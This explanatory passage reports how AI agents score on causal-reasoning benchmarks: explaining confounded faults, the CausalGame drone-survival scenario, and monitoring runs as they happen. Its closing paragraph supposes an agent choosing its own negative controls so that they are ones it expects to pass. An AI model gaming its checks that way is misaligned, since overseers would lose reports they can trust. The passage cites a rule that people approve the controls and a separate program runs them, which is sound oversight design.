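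Agents were worse at explaining the fault. They had to name a signal that marks the hidden cause, identify the variables correlated with the outcome only through confounding, and say which way each effective setting works. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a good enough explanation. Counting only those fixes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

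The explanation is the part most relevant to negative controls, because a negative control exposure must be linked to the outcome only through a confounder. But the benchmark assigns causal roles to familiar names at random, so background knowledge helps little. A real restart agent would be able to use the fact that a restart cannot prevent earlier errors, so it might choose controls better than these scores suggest. Record-keeping also limited some models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see the whole history instead of only its own notes and the latest result.

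MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) describes similar results from CausalGame, a benchmark led by the Abu Dhabi university. Agents design drones to survive a dangerous flight. In one scenario, a working antenna attracts enemy fire, so the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only the survivors may wrongly decide to protect the antenna. The best of 30 mostly older models kept 68% of its drones alive, short of the 75% needed to win. The five models with the best overall marks scored near the top for designing experiments but near the bottom for causal reasoning.

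Reading a control correctly during operation may be a separate skill from reading it afterwards. Canale and Soulis also asked models to watch runs as they unfolded and replace one action if necessary. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five at preventing them.

An agent that chose its own controls could also pick ones it expects to pass, even if no one intended this. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that neither the agents nor the safeguard being checked be able to alter the evidence or the criteria. Under this rule, the restart agent could propose and explain controls, but people would approve the list and a separate program would run the tests.
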